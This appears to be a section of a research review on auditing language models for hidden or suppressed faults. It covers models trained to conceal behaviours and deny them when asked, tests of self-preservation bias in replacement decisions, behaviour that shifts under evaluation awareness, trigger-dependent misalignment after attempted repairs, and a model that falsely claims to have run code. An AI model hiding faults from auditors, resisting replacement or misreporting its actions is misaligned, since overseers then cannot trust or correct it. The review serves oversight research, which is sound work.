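The researchers taught each of 14 behaviors in two ways. They trained models on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behavior. The resulting models often admitted what they did when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They used either SFT, with only answers that revealed nothing, or KTO, which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. With two ways of teaching each behavior and two ways of preventing confession,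 this produced 56 models.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigates each model. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and the researchers add one other tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent names up to ten behaviors it suspects, and it succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

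Across all 56 models, Sheshadri and colleagues' honesty vector lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% with chat alone to 22.3%. Steering often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Herbster and colleagues replaced this vector with their own, using the two methods that steer only activations below the honesty boundary, and tested the 28 models trained on documents. The table compares the results with those of the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, which has the model continue many automatically written pieces of raw text.

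| Extra tool, on document-trained models | Hidden behavior found (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42–44 |
| Original honesty vector | 35–39 |
| Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector | 83–91 |
| Text completion with automatically written prompts | 83–87 |

A well-built honesty vector doubled the discovery rate, but text completion did about as well without access to the model's activations. Herbster and colleagues credit both their training examples and their steering methods, but don't separate their effects. They also tested the easier half of the benchmark. For models that learned from conversations and had KTO training, Sheshadri and colleagues found an average success rate of only 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

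Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses if any of its ten is right. The benchmark therefore can't show how often an honesty vector would make a model with no hidden behavior report one. An auditor should treat any behavior reported under steering as a lead, then check whether the unsteered model behaves that way.

These results suggest that an honesty patch could make later audits easier. A patch against a specific fault, such as flattery, instead suppresses the behavior that the auditor is looking for.

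### Checking what a vector is really doing

A patch's label may also mislead auditors. A vector labeled "anti-sycophancy" might reduce flattery, or it might make the model contradict everyone. Auditors can detect this by testing both sides of each topic. The vector might also work only because any strong disturbance changes the model's answers. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed a test of whether a steering effect comes from the named concept.

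One experiment compared a difference-of-means anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B with 960 other directions. For a fair comparison, it scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11. It then measured how far each direction shifted the model toward the non-sycophantic answer on 128 two-choice questions. The anti-sycophancy vector had an average effect of 4.23.

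| Comparison directions | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the main components of the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Built from the same pairs of examples, with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The vector clearly beat random directions, which is the usual test. It narrowly failed against directions computed after randomly swapping labels, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.016 against a preset limit of 0.01. However, this swapping often produces a direction close to the original vector. A quarter of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the effect came from something other than sycophancy.

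The vector also failed a second requirement, which covered the questions where it worked worst. It pushed the model toward the sycophantic answer by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. Vectors that made Qwen and a DeepSeek model continue English text in French met both requirements, so the test can be passed. When three people rated open-ended answers, the evidence that steering corrected factual errors held for DeepSeek but not for Qwen. An automatic judge was too inaccurate to replace the human raters. Auditors should therefore test whether a patch does what its label says, even when the developer has already compared the vector with random ones.

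### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave better because it recognizes that someone is testing it, in which case good results are weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used steering to check for this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*.

Their test gives a model benchmark scores for two AI systems and asks whether the better one should replace the current one. The model answers once as the current system and once as the replacement. The researchers count it as self-preservation if the model recommends keeping the current system in the first role and switching in the second. They ran 1,000 such scenarios, then steered two models to suppress or strengthen evaluation awareness, the recognition that they were being tested. The table gives the self-preservation rate as a percentage.

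| Model | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7 | 56.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2 | 22.4 | 27.0 |

If the models had been hiding self-preservation during the test, suppressing their awareness of being tested should have raised the self-preservation rate. It didn't in either model. This evidence is limited because the unsteered models mentioned being tested in only about 1% of their outputs, which left little awareness to suppress. Qwen's results also varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points) that its changes may be due to chance.

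The last column suggests another way a patch could mislead an audit. Strengthening evaluation awareness lowered Nemotron's self-preservation rate by 16.8 points. A vector that makes the model act as if someone were testing it could therefore look to a developer like one that removes the fault. Migliarini and colleagues didn't test such a patch, but an auditor could check for one by suppressing evaluation awareness while the patch is active.

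A model might detect a patch and infer that something unusual is happening. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not covered in its training, named the concept 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms. The models were trained to do this, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model can detect a patch. They also became easier to steer, so detecting the vector didn't help them resist it.

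### Retraining that hides a fault

Fine-tuning can hide a fault from tests as well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment, and then tried to repair the model by training it on 10,000 good answers to ordinary questions. Misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, fell to almost zero. The rate was about ten times as high when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the original training.

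Even then the rate was only 0.41%, so this repair removed nearly all of the fault. Most of what remained came from two of the eight questions. Results were much worse when the good and bad examples were mixed in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions under the Python prompt, and GPT-4.1 to 31.2%. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with up to 90% insecure code.

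The cue can be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An auditor who doesn't know what was in the training data would have little reason to ask about fishing.

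Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training to explain the unwanted behavior and leaves it out afterwards. One dataset used to test it contained answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those examples. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying kept this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some models.

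Preventative steering works similarly, since it adds the trait's vector during training and then removes the vector. It may therefore leave a trait that returns when something produces similar activations. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this. A developer could test it by adding a weak version of the vector to the finished model and to a copy that wasn't trained on the bad data, then comparing how strongly each responds.

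### Relearning as a test

Tang and Khanna found that a little training can bring back a fault that a fix only suppressed. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an auditing method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

The auditor writes clear examples of a suspected behavior and fine-tunes the model on them, but lets only a small, randomly chosen share *p* of the trainable numbers change. The auditor then compares the result with training all of them:

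recovered share = (score after training a fraction *p*) / (score after training everything)

A model that already has the behavior reaches a high recovered share with few trainable parameters (*p*), while a model that has to learn it from nothing needs more. The auditor has to try several values of *p*, because neither model learns the behavior with too few parameters and both do with too many.

Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Training 5% of the numbers distinguished these models from harmless ones for all five behaviors, which ten prompting attacks failed to do. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to each hidden behavior. It also worked on a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims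 to have run code when it can't. Only an extensive search had found prompts that trigger this fault. At *p* = 5%, the recovered share was 0.64 for that behavior and zero for two behaviors that the search hadn't found.

This could be a good test for a steering patch embedded in the weights, since it doesn't require the original model or the input that triggers the fault. But Kane and colleagues didn't try it on a patched model or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to suspect the right fault and needs a similar model or an unrelated behavior for comparison.

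### Comparing the model with an earlier version

An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect can look for differences between two versions of a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The words most associated with that difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they used the difference as a steering vector, the model produced text similar to the fine-tuning data.

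An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with both versions did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The traces faded when unrelated text was mixed into the training data, and when the two were in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Mixing in ordinary examples helped one trained correction last, but it may also make a correction harder for auditors to recognize.

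Comparing predictions can work better than comparing activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's logit for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's, then counts which tokens most often show the largest increases. The method needs only the two models' logits. It found more relevant words than the activation method did, even when unrelated text outnumbered the special training data by two to one. In a model with many implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of them.

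These methods should find a steering patch more easily than they find fine-tuning. If a patch adds α*d* to the activation *h*, the difference between the two versions at that layer is

*h*′ − *h* = α*d*

for every token of the same text, so a single subtraction reveals the vector. An embedded projection is almost as plain. In the earlier example, the columns of *W* were (2, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), and the edit made both (0.8, −0.6). The difference is (−1.2, −1.6) and (0, 0), and both columns are multiples of *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Even without the original weights, an auditor could look for a direction along which none of the edited matrices can write, which is unlikely to occur by chance. To learn what the patch suppresses, the auditor could then steer the model along that direction and see which behavior becomes stronger. All of this follows from the formulas, but researchers have yet to try it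 in an audit.

Changes from fine-tuning are harder to read. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the largest component of the difference between two sets of weights. This worked well on AuditBench models trained on documents but barely helped with those trained on conversations. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tried to distinguish harmful from harmless fine-tuning. It scored detectors by how often they ranked a harmful update above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. An existing detector that used only the weights scored 0.57 to 0.66. The paper's own method, TRACE, scored 0.23 on backdoors and reached 0.72 only after the researchers gave it a backdoor for reference. A detector built for one kind of training can therefore miss another. A developer trying to hide a fault may also be able to defeat any single method,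 so auditors should use several.

### Finding and reversing weight edits

Edits to facts are easier to detect. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an early study, used classifiers to detect edits from the probabilities a model gave to possible answers. Using the top 10 probabilities instead of the top 1,000 usually changed the classifiers' performance by less than five points, so an auditor may not need a model's full output. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the edited weights to identify the inserted answer with up to 99% accuracy without knowing the question, and they reversed up to 94% of the edits.

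A weight edit can be reversed because the old fact is often still in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that switches off selected parts of the edited weights. The mask reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and more than 70% of new ones, so different edits seem to depend on the same parts of the matrices. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these methods suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it, so a weight edit, much like a steering patch, can leave the original fact hidden in the model.

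An auditor who finds an edit still has to test the model, because the behavior it suppressed can return after further fine-tuning even if the edit remains in the weights. Edits to habits may also be harder to reverse than edits to facts. A method such as Steer2Edit changes many components by different amounts, and nobody appears to have tested these detectors on it.

### What a patch record should contain

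Most of these methods work better, or only work at all, when the auditor has the model from before the fix. None of the studies proposes a standard record for patches, but their methods suggest what a developer would need to keep:

- the weights from before the fix, with a checksum so that the auditor can confirm they are the right ones
- for a steering patch, the vector, layer, token positions, strength and formula, along with any detector and its threshold
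- for an embedded patch or a weight edit, the exact change to each matrix and the order in which the developer made the changes
- for fine-tuning, the training examples and the system prompts that came with them, since either can become a cue for the fault
- the examples that first revealed the fault, the test used to measure it, and the results with and without the fix
- the products and versions that use the fix, including quantized ones, and the dates when it was active

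With this record, an auditor could run the same tests on the model with and without the fix, using the prompts that users' products send. The tests should include related behavior and inputs that resemble the original training data, because the developer will already have checked the obvious cases. If the provider hosts the model, the auditor also needs a way to switch off a separate patch and confirmation of which version answered each question.

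Later training complicates the comparison. If a developer embeds a patch and then fine-tunes the model, subtracting the patch produces a model that nobody has trained or used. Its faults could come from the original model, the later data or the subtraction. A cleaner comparison needs an unpatched copy given the same later training, like the controls Glass and colleagues used. That means running each update twice, so a developer might do it only for faults serious enough to justify the extra training.
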